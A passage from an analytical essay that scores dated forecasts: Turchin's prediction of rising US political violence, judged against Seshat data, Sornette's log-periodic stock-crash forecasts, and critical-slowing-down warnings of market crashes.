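| Turchin's threshold | more than 100 | none set | about 1,700 | more than 5 |

This count may miss a few entries from August and September 2020, where the pages dating from December 2025 join those from February 2026. Seshat describes the data for 2010 to 2025 as a work in progress, and the listing omits the murder of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025, one of that year's best-known political killings. But no plausible correction would add the about 1,300 deaths needed to reach 5 per million.

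The number of events is much closer to its threshold, so a few entries could change whether it is met. Two shootings seem to be listed twice. The one in Jacksonville, Florida, is entered under both 26 and 27 August 2023, with three deaths each time, and the one in Springfield, Missouri, under both 15 and 16 March 2020, with four deaths each time. Without the two repeats, the total for 2020 to 2024 is 99. Any missing entries from 2020 could push it back above 100, and the total for 2021 to 2025 will very probably pass 100 once Seshat has added the rest of 2025. It seems fair to treat Turchin's forecast as having met this threshold.

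It is less clear whether violence actually increased, because most of the growth comes from events with a single death, which rose from 4 to 40. Events with two or more deaths rose from 53 to 61. A change of sources is a more believable explanation than a tenfold rise in single-death attacks while deadlier ones barely changed. From July 2020, the database draws on Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a project that monitors political violence and protest around the world. Seshat cites ACLED for 65 of the 101 entries in 2020 to 2024, and for 38 of the 40 with one death. For many of the larger shootings, it cites a list of mass killings since 2006 that draws on Associated Press data.

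In Turchin's defence, the unusual period may be 2015 to 2019, not 2020 to 2024. Between 1780 and 2010, 48% of the events in the database had one death, which is close to the 40% share in 2020 to 2024. The 7% share in 2015 to 2019 suggests that the compilers missed many small events. But correcting for this also removes most of the increase. If single-death events had made up 40% of the total in 2015 to 2019 as well, there would have been about 88 events in those years, and the rise to 101 would be 15% instead of the 77% in the raw figures.

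Other years suggest the same problem. The listing has 22 entries for 2014, a pace that would give 110 in five years, then 12 for 2015 and 9 for 2016. Some of the 2014 entries look like repeats, and many are dated the first of the month, so whoever compiled them probably used a different method. The drop in entries is therefore weak evidence that American political violence halved in 2015.

Turchin had seen this danger in 2012, when he wrote that the database held only a sample of events, which was good enough for studying change over time as long as the share it captured stayed roughly constant. He also estimated that share for riots, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. One source listed 538 riots and another listed 307, with 115 appearing in both. If the sources were independent, the true number was about 538 × 307 / 115, or 1,436. Together they listed 730, about half. The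 database may therefore greatly undercount the peaks of 1870, 1920 and 1970. A modern monitoring project probably catches most deadly events, so its counts can more easily pass a threshold based on the old ones.

### Which killings count

Turchin's database divides political violence into four types according to who attacks whom. Riots are between groups, while in a lynching a group kills one or a few people. In terrorism, one or a few people try to kill many members of a social category, which can be an ethnic group, a school, a business or society as a whole. In an assassination, a single person is killed as a member of such a category.

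Of the 101 entries for 2020 to 2024, 84 are terrorism, 8 are riots, 7 are assassinations and 2 are lynchings. From 1780 to 2010, riots made up 56% of events and lynchings 28%. Seshat labels 16 of the recent entries as attacks on workplaces or places of education, including the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the deadliest entry in the period. It labels only eight as political or anti-government. Another 59 have no such label, but they can still be political, as the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 was.

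Turchin explained in the 2012 article why he included rampages. The gunman usually attacks people because they represent something, such as a school or a company, and could just as well have shot others in their place. Most such attackers die or go to prison for life, so Turchin regards rampages as a kind of suicide terrorism. Some readers will find this far-fetched, but he settled on the definition five years before the forecast and did not widen it to reach 100.

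The list does not always follow his own rules. For example, he excluded killing sprees by current or former inmates of mental institutions, but the list includes the October 2023 shooting of 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, labeled "Mental".

Rampages are also probably not the kind of violence the theory predicts. The theory is about rival elites and the discontented people they mobilise, but a man who opens fire in a supermarket needs no faction or followers. Clionadh Raleigh, who heads ACLED, the project that supplied most of the recent entries, takes this view of much recent American violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes her as saying that those involved in school shootings, racially motivated assaults and killings of officials and executives "are not partisan or even coherently political". She blames the vulnerability of a polarised, heavily armed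 society to individual violence.

Turchin acknowledges that individual attackers dominate the current peak and calls this an interesting new observation. In 2012 he found that no single form of violence dominated the peaks around 1870, 1920 or 1970. He forecast another peak like those, and the count may have reached the level he named, but the kind of violence was different.

### Medicine and the very large attacks

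In 2017 Turchin gave two reasons for treating the death figures with care. The first is that doctors now save many gunshot victims who would have died a century ago. This lowers the number of deaths and also keeps some attacks out of the database, which only includes events with at least one death. Better medicine must explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if doctors were saving about four out of five of the people who would once have died. That seems far too many, particularly in comparison with 1970.

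The second reason is that a few very large attacks can dominate the total, because deaths per event follow a heavy-tailed distribution. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and accounts for the database's entire peak in the 1990s. The shootings in Orlando in 2016 and Las Vegas in 2017 account for 109 of the 428 deaths in 2015 to 2019. Without them, that period would have had slightly fewer deaths than the next one. A single catastrophic attack could also have pushed the total past the threshold and made the theory look right by chance.

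These are good reasons to prefer counting events, and Turchin had made the case in 2012, when he called the absolute numbers of deaths per million "meaningless" because the database is only a sample. But he knew this when he set the threshold in 2017, and he still included deaths. A dated forecast is supposed to prevent forecasters from dropping a measure after seeing that it failed. By Turchin's own wording, the theory is wrong, but that seems too harsh given its long historical record and how noisy the measure is. It is fairer to say that the forecast clearly missed on deaths and barely succeeded on events, with the help of better record-keeping.

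### Narrower counts and threats

Researchers with stricter definitions find far fewer deaths. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, counted 79 people murdered in politically motivated terrorist attacks between January 2020 and 10 September 2025. That is about 0.2 per million over five years, less than a twentieth of Turchin's threshold. Cato excludes the July 2025 shooting in Manhattan, for example, because the gunman's target was the National Football League, while Seshat lists it as terrorism.

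Nowrasteh (2026), in *Politically Motivated Killers*, extended this work to all such attacks since 1975. He counts only premeditated killings with a wider political, religious or social goal, which excludes hate crimes that grow out of an argument, and he leaves out attackers who die. Seshat seems to include them, since it gives two deaths for the attempt on Trump, in which one person at the rally was killed. Nowrasteh finds no increase in these killings over time, and a Cato Institute summary gives 2014 to 2016 as the deadliest three years, before Turchin's forecast period began. The institute opposes new counterterrorism powers, so it has a motive for stressing how rare these murders are. But the Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, also found few extremist-related killings in 2024. Its count was 13, according to RSIS's *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond*, half of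 Seshat's 26 deaths for that year.

Death counts can also understate the political importance of violence, which Nowrasteh accepts as the best criticism of his work. The assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Martin Luther King and Robert F. Kennedy add only three deaths to the total for the 1960s, but they changed the course of American politics. He knows of no non-arbitrary way to give such murders extra weight.

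Attacks and threats, including those that kill nobody, have risen more clearly. Kleinfeld (2026), in *Political Violence Overview 2026*, cites data from START, a terrorism research centre, which recorded 34.5% more terrorism and targeted violence in the first eight months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Domestic attacks and plots against the government reached their highest level since at least 1994, although there were only 20 in 2025, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades*. Threats against members of Congress rose from roughly 900 in 2016 to nearly 15,000 in 2025, according to Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence*.

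American politics probably did become more menacing in the years Turchin picked out, but he did not forecast a rise in threats, which would have been a striking success. Threats are also weak evidence for his theory in particular, because they take almost no effort to send and about two-thirds of threats and harassment have no ideological motive. Experts disagree about whether the attacks amount to a new era of political violence, and some of those interviewed for Scientific American's *Is the U.S. in a new era of political violence?* think it is unclear.

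The most recent evidence on political violence is conflicting. In April 2026 the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, warned that the year was on a "dangerous trajectory" (Princeton SPIA, 2026). By November, its data showed that threats and harassment against local officials, which had jumped around the time of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, had fallen to the lowest level since the group began collecting data. *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026) reports this decline alongside a survey by Garen Wintemute, who has questioned the same group of more than 7,500 people at regular intervals for four years. Support for political violence fell on 51 of his 53 indicators. The weeks of early voting before the midterm elections also passed without major incidents.

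Kleinfeld, who studies political violence at the Carnegie Endowment, does not think the danger is over. The Princeton group asked her to use its numbers with caution because local officials still report a lot of harassment in surveys. A month earlier, *The New York Times* had published an investigation that found thousands of violent threats against elected officials since 2024. Officeholders told the paper that the problem was getting worse, according to Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026).

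A lasting decline in violence would not by itself refute structural-demographic theory. Turchin and Korotayev put the median length of unstable periods at 10 to 15 years, so one that began soon after 2010 could be ending about now. But if violence fell for several years while wages, elite competition and public debt stayed as bad as before, the index would have produced a false alarm. Kleinfeld's best guess is that Americans saw how bad things could get and drew back. Turchin uses similar swings in public mood to explain the shorter 50-year cycle, but the index leaves them out.

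### Forecasts for twelve more countries

Turchin has begun a series of posts updating his American data, which ended in 2015. In the first post, *The Structural-Demographic State of America*, Turchin (2025) writes that journalists regularly ask him for a forecast for their own country, such as Germany, Brazil or Japan. He tells them that a proper forecast needs a computational model, data on how the structural variables have changed over time, and a range of possible paths to allow for the choices people may make.

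His team now plans to build such models for twelve present-day states and publish predictions for the coming decades. This could be a much better test than the American forecasts, which concern one country and one wave of unrest. With twelve countries, Turchin could check whether those with the highest stress have more unrest than those with the lowest.

To make that comparison fair, the team would need to fix its sources in advance, since adding a new one can itself create a rise in the data. It would also need to attach probabilities to its predictions and compare them with each country's historical average. Most of all, it should predict calm for some of the twelve countries. If the models predict more unrest everywhere, one global shock could make all the forecasts come true together, as may have happened in western Europe after 2010.

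## Predicting stock-market crashes from accelerating, oscillating prices

Turchin's forecasts take years to score, and each concerns a single wave of unrest. Forecasts of share prices can be tested faster, since they can fail within weeks. Didier Sornette, a physicist who worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, and later at ETH Zurich, has made a well-documented attempt to predict crashes. He argues that a speculative bubble produces a mathematical pattern in prices that can be used to estimate roughly when the bubble will end. His group's public record includes a clear failure, a near miss, and sealed forecasts whose results are hard to distinguish from luck.

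### From imitation to acceleration

The idea came from research on rocket parts. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, recall that in 1991 Sornette was trying to predict when pressure tanks for the European Ariane rockets would fail, and came to see the rupture of their composite materials as a collective process with warning signals that speed up in a recognisable way. In 1996 two teams, one of them Sornette's, independently proposed that markets approach crashes in a similar way.

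In a market, the collective process is imitation. Traders who are unsure what a share is worth copy one another, so buying attracts more buying. If they become pessimistic, imitation can also make them all sell together. The more closely traders follow one another, the more likely a small disturbance is to set off a crash.

The theory then links the risk of a crash to the price. Suppose a crash would wipe out 25% of a share's value and has a 0.4% chance of happening tomorrow. That risk costs investors an average of 0.1% a day, so they will hold the share only if it gains at least 0.1% a day as long as there is no crash. If imitation grows and the chance rises to 2%, they need 0.5% a day. The price therefore accelerates as the risk of a crash rises. In ordinary exponential growth, the percentage gain is the same each day, but here it keeps rising, so the price grows faster than exponentially.

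A crash is never certain in this account, because the bubble can also end with the price levelling off. MIT Technology Review (2009) quotes the group's argument that even investors who know about the bubble and when it will end can rationally stay in for the large returns, because they may escape the crash.

Sornette also expects the price to swing above and below its accelerating path, with each swing shorter than the last. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) gives two possible reasons. Some traders follow trends while others buy when shares look cheap, and because both groups act with a delay, they push the price too far in each direction. Alternatively, the swings may reflect how traders are organised in layers, from individuals to trading floors, banks and currency blocks. The case for the swings is weaker than the case for acceleration. Sornette and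 Johansen caution that many mechanisms produce such swings, including some in systems nowhere near a critical point.

### The formula

The log-periodic power law, or LPPL, combines the acceleration and the swings:

ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

Here p(t) is the price on day t, and ln is the natural logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, so a line that curves upwards means faster growth than that. The formula has seven parameters:

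| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tc | The critical date, when the bubble is most likely to end |
| A | The logarithm of the price that the formula reaches at tc |
| B | The size of the acceleration; negative in a bubble, because the price is still below its final level |
| m | The shape of the acceleration; between 0 and 1, so that growth speeds up without the price becoming infinite |
| C | The size of the swings |
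| ω | The pace at which the swings shorten |
| φ | The point in the cycle at which the swings stand |

Ignoring the swings, if m is 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time the number of days left before the critical date falls to a quarter. A price that rises 0.2% a day with 100 days to go will rise 0.4% a day with 25 days to go and 0.8% a day with about six. If ω is 6.9, the time left at each peak of the swings is about 40% of the time left at the previous one, so a peak 250 days before the critical date would be followed by peaks about 100, 40 and 16 days before it.

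At the critical date, the growth rate in the formula becomes infinite. No real price can grow infinitely fast, so the price must stop following the formula around then, and Sornette takes this change to be the end of the bubble.

### From a fit to a window

The forecaster must find the seven values that bring the curve closest to past prices, and those values depend on which stretch of history is used. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, describe a routine meant to reduce this dependence. Each week they scan thousands of price series and cut each into many overlapping pieces with different start and end dates. In the first version, the pieces were 110 to 1,500 days long. They fit the formula to every piece, discard the fits whose parameters fall outside an accepted range, and keep the assets with the strongest pattern. They then use the gaps between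 curve and price to create ten artificial price histories and fit the formula to those too.

This gives many critical dates. The group drops the earliest and latest fifth and publishes the range of the rest, which it treats as having a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble. A wider range, dropping only 5% at each end, is supposed to have a 90% chance.

The number of fits that survive can vary widely. For Brazilian shares in 2009, the pattern appeared in 69 of the 212 pieces tested. For an index of European corporate bonds, it appeared in only 11 of 619. The group still issued forecasts for both.

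The forecast gives a period in which a bubble should end, either in a crash or in a slowdown. This is consistent with the theory, but it makes the forecast easier to satisfy. A 30% collapse and a market that stops rising quickly would both count as successes, although the difference would matter a great deal to an investor who had sold everything.

### Nine alarms in Hong Kong

Sornette and Johansen tested an early version on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1980 to 1999. They moved forward one week at a time, fitting about a year and a half of prices at each step. They counted a fit as an alarm only if m was between 0.1 and 0.8, ω was between 6 and 9, B was negative, and similar stretches of data gave similar results. Of the nine alarms, five preceded declines of 30% to 50%. Two more, which they call marginal, preceded declines of about 15% and 20%, and the other two were false. The method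 also missed a fall of about 25% in 1990.

To compare these results with chance, Sornette and Johansen divided the 20 years into 120 two-month periods, six of which contained a crash. Nine alarms placed at random would catch 0.45 crashes on average. Counting only the five clear hits, they put the probability of doing that well by chance at about four in a million. Even if there had been 11 crashes, the probability would be about one in 4,000.

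These impressive odds come from a retrodiction whose criteria were based partly on the outcomes being tested. The accepted range for ω came from earlier crashes, and the evidence offered for it includes eight Hong Kong bubbles, most of them from the period under test. The researchers also decided which declines counted after seeing them. They set aside most of the other large declines that the method had missed because these came in the turbulent periods after those it had identified.

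Beating random dates is also a weak test. Prices have usually risen a long way before a crash, so raising an alarm after every unusually steep rise would beat chance too. The calculation does not show whether the formula improves on that simple rule. Nor does it test the critical date, because an alarm counted as a hit if a large fall followed, whether or not the formula had given the right day. The result is decent evidence that steep, accelerating rises in Hong Kong were fragile, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted when they would end.

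### The antibubble of 2002

In August 2002, Sornette began posting a much bolder forecast on his website. He and his colleague Wei-Xing Zhou believed American shares had been in an "antibubble" since their peak in 2000. An antibubble is the same pattern in reverse. Pessimistic investors imitate one another and drive prices down in swings that grow longer with time after the critical date. Their precedent was Japan, where shares had declined for years after 1990.

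LeCompte's *When Stock Market Models Crash* compares the successive forecasts with the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. In the first forecast, the index would rise to about 1,000 in the first half of 2003, fall below 700 by the middle of 2004, and recover to about 800 a year later. The index reached about 1,000 in June 2003, as predicted, but then kept rising. It was above 1,100 in mid-2004 and at about 1,200 in mid-2005, roughly 60% and 50% higher than forecast.

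A forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The index stood at about 940 when Sornette made his prediction, so that forecast would have been about 15% too low in mid-2004, whereas Sornette's was at least 36% too low.

The details of the prediction kept changing. In December 2002, Dumé (2002) reported in *Anti-bubbles hint at fragile economic prospects* a forecast that the recovery would last only until the following spring. *Bear market to return with a vengeance, says physicist* reported a forecast of a slow fall of around 30%, beginning by the end of 2003. As the market rose in the spring of 2003, Sornette lowered the expected minimum to just under 600 in his monthly updates. He and Zhou wrote in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that they stood by the prediction.

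Zhou and Sornette later concluded, in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"*, that the antibubble had ended in dollars but continued when they measured the same index in pounds, euros or gold. They argued that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had distorted the dollar figures. This is a legitimate hypothesis, and the dollar had indeed weakened, but it is a poor defence of the forecast. The published numbers were in dollars, and a forecaster who can switch currencies after the event has several chances to be right.

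In December 2004, Sornette stopped the monthly updates and wrote that the predictions for the United States had "not been verified". He blamed the assumption that imitation among investors explained everything, which left out the economy, the Federal Reserve and the dollar. Because the updates were public, anyone could check that the predictions had failed.

Zhou and Sornette (2005), in *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, added interest rates, exchange rates and market volatility to the formula, one at a time and in combination. To their surprise, the model that best fitted past prices had no economic factors. It was a more elaborate version of the original formula, with nine parameters instead of seven, and it implied that the market was "not yet ready for a solid recovery". According to LeCompte, the new curve put the S&P 500 at about 1,080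 by the end of 2005 and 980 by the end of 2006. The index was at about 1,230 when LeCompte made the comparison, and it ended 2006 above 1,400. The forecast was again too low, and the reason may well have been the same as before.

Other market forecasters also have poor records. LeCompte's website has graded 1,206 predictions by 42 well-known commentators since 2022 and found 41% of them right, while always predicting a rise would have been right 62% of the time. Any method that mainly warns of falls is at a disadvantage because shares usually go up.

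### Oil in 2008 and Shanghai in 2009

Sornette's group did better with bubbles during the financial crisis. Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009), in *The Chinese Equity Bubble*, state that the group had correctly identified the American housing boom and the 2008 oil bubble, with ranges for their crash dates. Oil did peak in July 2008 and then collapse. However, the forecasters drew up this list of successes themselves and left out the antibubble, so it cannot show how often the method works.

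The forecast for Chinese shares is easier to judge because Bastiaensen and colleagues published it on 10 July 2009, before the outcome. The Shanghai Composite index had risen 65% that year, and they gave 17 to 27 July as the 60% window for a crash. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2009) describes what followed. On 29 July the index had its steepest drop since the previous November. It recovered to a peak on 4 August, eight days after the window closed, and lost 22% over the month. None of the other 88 national and regional indices that Bloomberg tracked fell as far.

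*New Scientist* reported this as a successful prediction of a fall "by 10 August". The mathematician John Baez, who had followed the forecast on his blog, could not reconcile that date with the published window, although the date may refer to a wider window. In *SSE Composite Index Bubble II*, Baez (2009) wrote that he did not really know what to think when someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 27 July and it happens on 4 August. Strictly, the forecast missed its window, but sound 60% forecasts should miss four times in ten, and missing such a large fall by eight days suggests more skill than missing it by eight months would.

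Eric Forgy, a commenter on the post who worked in quantitative finance, objected that a model that gives a high chance of a large fall might also give an unusually high chance of a large rise, in which case it has only detected that the market is volatile. To rule this out, one would have to compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses only recent volatility. LeCompte also complains that Jiang and colleagues never tested whether an investor could have profited from the method, and suspects that they found some of their results by searching through past data.

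Baez suggested stating exactly what the theory predicts and running many more trials in secret, so that the forecasts could not influence the market. Two months later, Sornette's group began an experiment that met most of these conditions.

### The sealed forecasts

The Financial Bubble Experiment, as the group called its sealed forecasts, tested whether researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends and whether they can predict the time of its end better than chance. To prove when it had written each forecast, the group posted a digital fingerprint of the document in a public archive, then released the document itself about six months later. The fingerprint is a string of characters that would be different if anyone changed a single letter of the document. The group also announced in advance how many assets each volume covered, so it could not quietly drop its failures.

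Sornette and colleagues did not define success before starting, though they acknowledged that they "would have liked in principle" to do so and left the matter for future work. They also tried to predict moderate corrections instead of great crashes, because crashes like that of 1987 come once or twice a decade and a proper test would take longer than an academic career. This was a sensible choice, but it meant that even a perfect score would not have shown that the method can predict great crashes, which matter most.

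The first volume covered four assets. The group sealed three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and the fourth, for cotton, on 23 December. It opened all four on 3 May 2010.

| Asset | 60% window | What the price did | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November | Growth stalled in the window; an 11% fall came later | Success |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October to 16 January | Growth had slowed before the forecast; no fall larger than 0.7% | Bubble had already ended |
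| Gold | 5 November to 25 February | Fell 13%, starting in the window | Success |
| Cotton | 31 December to 16 March | Fell 12% in the window, then rebounded | Partial success or failure |

The group counted two of its four forecasts as successes, but which two succeeded depends on the criterion. Brazilian shares fell about two weeks after even the 90% window had closed. The group still called the forecast a success because the growth rate and the share of days with gains had dropped inside the window. Cotton fell when predicted, but the group hesitated to call that forecast a success because the bubble seemed to continue. If falls had been the criterion, cotton would have been a hit and Brazil a miss, leaving the total at two.

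The group did not calculate how many falls would begin inside its windows by chance, but a rough estimate is possible for the three assets that fell by more than 10%. Suppose each fall was equally likely to begin on any day between the forecast and 27 April 2010, when the group's data ended. The 60% windows covered about 15% of that time for Brazil, 60% for cotton and 64% for gold. An average of 1.4 of the three falls would then begin inside the windows by chance, compared with the two that did. A fall in gold was even more likely to begin inside its 90% window by chance, since that window ran until September, four months after the group published the results.

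The group's confirmation that the bubbles had existed was also partly circular. One of its tests was a new "bubble index", which measures how well the LPPL formula fits the prices. The group had diagnosed the bubbles because the formula fit well, so a second measure of fit adds little. The group wrote that it would not have chosen the bonds if it had used the index. That is a reasonable lesson, but only further forecasts could show whether the index improves the method.

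In the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) named seven assets as of 12 May 2010. They gave a diagnosis but no date for cotton, gold and oil. The 60% windows for the other four were 5 June to 5 July for palladium, 2 June to 4 August for platinum, 5 July to 12 August for the Nasdaq share index, and 18 May to 16 July for an index of American property shares. The volume contains no scores and refers readers to an analysis on the group's website.

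For the third and much larger volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) used prices up to 10 November 2010 to diagnose 27 bubbles and gave time windows for 25 of them. They opened the forecasts in May 2011 and rated each one good, neutral or bad, on a scale they described as "somewhat subjective". They rated the bubble diagnosis good for 24 of the 27 assets and bad for none. They rated at least 15 of the 25 time windows good and at least three bad.

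The 15 good windows are weaker evidence than 15 separate successes would be, because most of these assets moved together. At least 20 of the 25 had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data in the forecast, and 23 of the 90% windows had already begun by that day. A forecaster who predicted a correction "some time in the next month" for every asset would have predicted the same correction without any formula.

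Cases outside the November fall are more informative, and Woodard and colleagues clearly left four cases unmarked as part of it. Their window for F5 Networks, a technology company, ran from late December to early March, and they rated it as good. They rated the window for the Jakarta share index as neutral and those for Starbucks and United Rentals, an equipment-hire company, as bad. Four cases are too few to establish the method's accuracy, but these don't show the accuracy that the full list suggests.

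The group deserves some credit for November, when it announced 27 bubbles just as a broad correction was arriving. This may have been one real success. The researchers scan thousands of assets every week, so they could have checked whether the 27 fell sooner or further than similar assets they had passed over. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the 27 fell because they were bubbles or because prices were falling generally.

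### Close fits and uncertain dates

Critics often object first to the formula's seven parameters, which let it follow almost any rising curve. Part of the answer is that the forecaster has to search for only four of them, tc, m, ω and φ, because simple algebra then gives the best values of A, B and C. In 2013, Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette removed φ from the search too by rewriting the swings as the sum of a sine and a cosine. The forecaster also rejects fits with implausible parameter values.

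These measures make the best fit easier to find and rule out some absurd fits, but they do not make a close fit informative. Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (November 2026) showed this in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, using simulated data from communication networks. They fitted the formula to smooth curves without log-periodic swings, including a plain power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. In each case the formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation, about as much as it did for curves generated from the formula itself.

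They then looked for a test that could tell the real pattern from the imitation. Requiring at least three full cycles still let through 85% of the plain power laws and 60% of the pure-noise series, because the fitting procedure produced spurious rapid swings. When they also required the swings to be statistically significant and to explain a good part of the variation the power law left unexplained, the test accepted every genuine case and gave no false positives.

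In their more realistic simulation, which did not have the pattern built in, overloaded nodes failed and passed their traffic to their neighbours. The formula gave no reliable warning in any of 12 collapses. Critical slowing down, a more general warning sign based on how slowly a system recovers from disturbances, worked in three, and a machine-learning classifier trained on earlier collapses worked in all 12. These results show that a cascade of failures need not produce the pattern, and that Sornette's group needs better evidence than a close fit. They don't show that markets lack the pattern, because none of the tests involved share prices.

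Even if markets follow the formula exactly, the critical date may be hard to find. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) fitted the formula to the 834 days before the 1987 crash in Hong Kong, starting from 20,000 different sets of parameter values. Changing some combinations of parameters worsened the fit at least a billion times more than changing others. The critical date belonged to the combinations that affected the fit least, because adjusting the timing of the swings can offset a change in the date. Many different critical dates therefore fit the same prices almost equally well, and adding or removing a single day of data can sometimes make a detected bubble disappear.

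Brée and colleagues next created 1,000 artificial price histories that followed the formula exactly, apart from realistic noise. Averaged over all of them, the estimated critical date settled on the true one about 60 trading days in advance. But investors have only one history, and for a single history the typical error was about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days to go, the typical error was about 30 days, and the 95% range ran from the present day to 120 days ahead. Brée and colleagues expected larger errors in real markets, since they had chosen the crash that the formula fits best.

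Jeevanige and colleagues got much better results on data that followed the formula, with errors of only a few steps when predicting up to 400 steps ahead. The type of noise probably explains the difference. Brée and colleagues used noise that persists from one day to the next, as the gaps between the formula and real share prices do. Such noise can drift for weeks and look like part of a swing. If the noise in the network data was mostly independent from one step to the next, it would largely cancel out.

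Sornette's group relied on a single best fit in its early papers, but because many fits are nearly as good, it now publishes a range of dates drawn from all of them. Brée and colleagues welcome the change but doubt that the range shows how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, because moving the start and end of the data only shows how unstable the estimate is. They recommend Bayesian methods designed for such models. A direct test would check whether the 60% ranges contain the end of the bubble about 60% of the time, but that requires many independent cases and an agreed definition of the end.

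The swings, the most distinctive part of the formula, may also improve its predictions less than the theory suggests. Sornette and Johansen say that the swings greatly improve the estimate of the critical date, because the fit can "lock in" on them. But when Brée and colleagues removed them and fitted only the acceleration to the real prices they tested, the estimated date was only slightly less precise.

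Researchers also disagree about which data to use. The economist James Feigenbaum found that the swings before the 1987 crash were statistically significant in the full data but not when he left out the last year. The shortened series put the crash in June 1986, more than a year too early. Sornette and Johansen replied that the months nearest the critical date carry most of the information, and that discarding them is like studying boiling water without going near the boiling point. They also said they would have rejected Feigenbaum's fit because one of its values was meaningless.

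The reply is fair as a point about physics, but it helps a forecaster less, because nobody knows before a crash that the latest data come from the final months before it. An analyst in mid-1986 would have had exactly the data that Feigenbaum used. Rejecting bad fits is a safeguard only if the rules for rejection are set beforehand, and Sornette and Johansen admitted that they had not yet published a precise method for making predictions. The starting date also leaves room for choice. It is supposed to be the date of the lowest price since the previous crash, but according to Brée and colleagues, the researchers had moved it later for half of the eight Hong Kong bubbles. The sealed forecasts largely dealt with this problem by using many starting dates and a fixed routine.

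Researchers have as much freedom in defining a crash as in choosing data, and the definition affects how accurate the method appears. Brée and colleagues examined a claim that the method had few false positives, on the grounds that all five bubbles it had identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before "well-known crashes". They defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and found 12 in the period. Only two of the five bubbles preceded one of these crashes, so under this definition the method had three false alarms and missed ten crashes.

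## Warning signals, bank networks and simulated economies

Sornette uses his formula to look for one particular curve in prices. Other modellers measure how quickly a market recovers from small disturbances, trace how losses would spread from bank to bank, or simulate an entire economy firm by firm. Their most accurate forecast was of how far British output would fall in the 2020 lockdown, but they made it knowing that the lockdown had already begun.

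### Slow recovery as a warning

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change moves a system into a different state. Ecologists and climate scientists often picture the system as a ball in a bowl. As the threshold approaches, the bowl becomes shallower, and a nudged ball takes longer to roll back. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down. It appeals to researchers because they can look for it in a single series of measurements without knowing how the system works.

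The simplest model of it is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the distance from the normal level on day t, and a is the share of that distance left the next day. If a is 0.5, 3% of a disturbance remains after five days. If a is 0.9, 59% remains, and if a reaches 1, the system never recovers. Researchers can estimate a from data because it equals the autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's value and the next.

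Slower recovery also makes the swings larger, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. If the noise has variance σ², each day's variance is a² times the previous day's, plus σ². Once the variance V has settled, V = a²V + σ², so

V = σ²/(1 − a²)

Raising the autocorrelation a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance about fourfold, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ². Doubling the typical size of the shocks also quadruples the variance but leaves a unchanged. Rising variance alone may therefore mean only that the shocks are getting bigger, while a rise in both variance and autocorrelation suggests the system is losing its ability to recover.

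The signal appears only under certain conditions. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists several: the system must drift slowly and steadily towards its threshold, the shocks must be small and fairly simple, and the data must be plentiful. A sudden shock can push a system past its threshold with no slowing beforehand.

### Sixteen alarms on the Dow

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues looked for rising variance and rising autocorrelation in three American share indices before the crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2008. They also examined the Dow Jones before the 1929 crash, and a German and a British index before the crashes of 2000 and 2008. Variance generally rose before the crashes, but autocorrelation did not. The researchers infer that markets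 did not become slower to recover and that increasingly large shocks caused the crashes.

A search of 115 years of Dow data tested whether rising variance could still be a useful warning. It found 16 strong rises, of which nine came before a crisis and seven (44%) were false alarms.

That rate depends on allowing years for a crisis to follow an alarm. One of the nine successes was an alarm that ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash of 1929. Another began in December 1995, over four years before the dot-com crash. An investor who sold then would have missed a doubling of the Dow, which has never fallen back to its 1995 level, even at the bottom of the 2009 slump. If a crisis had to begin within a year of the start of the alarm, only seven of the 16 alarms would count as correct. One of those seven is listed as an Israeli "oil crisis" in October 1983. This seems to be the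 collapse of Israeli bank shares that month, which barely counts as a crisis for the Dow.

The definition of a crisis can also make the record look worse than it is. Guttal and colleagues count an alarm from November 1959 to April 1961 as false, although the Dow lost about a quarter of its value between December 1961 and June 1962.

The four big crashes are a fairer test because the researchers chose them before the search. From the dates they give, the alarm was on for about 22 of the 115 years, or 19% of the time. Three of the four crashes began while it was on, and the fourth, in 1929, began ten days after it had stopped. Alarms placed at random would have caught fewer than one on average. The method seems to have some predictive skill, though the researchers knew the crash dates when they set the threshold for an alarm.

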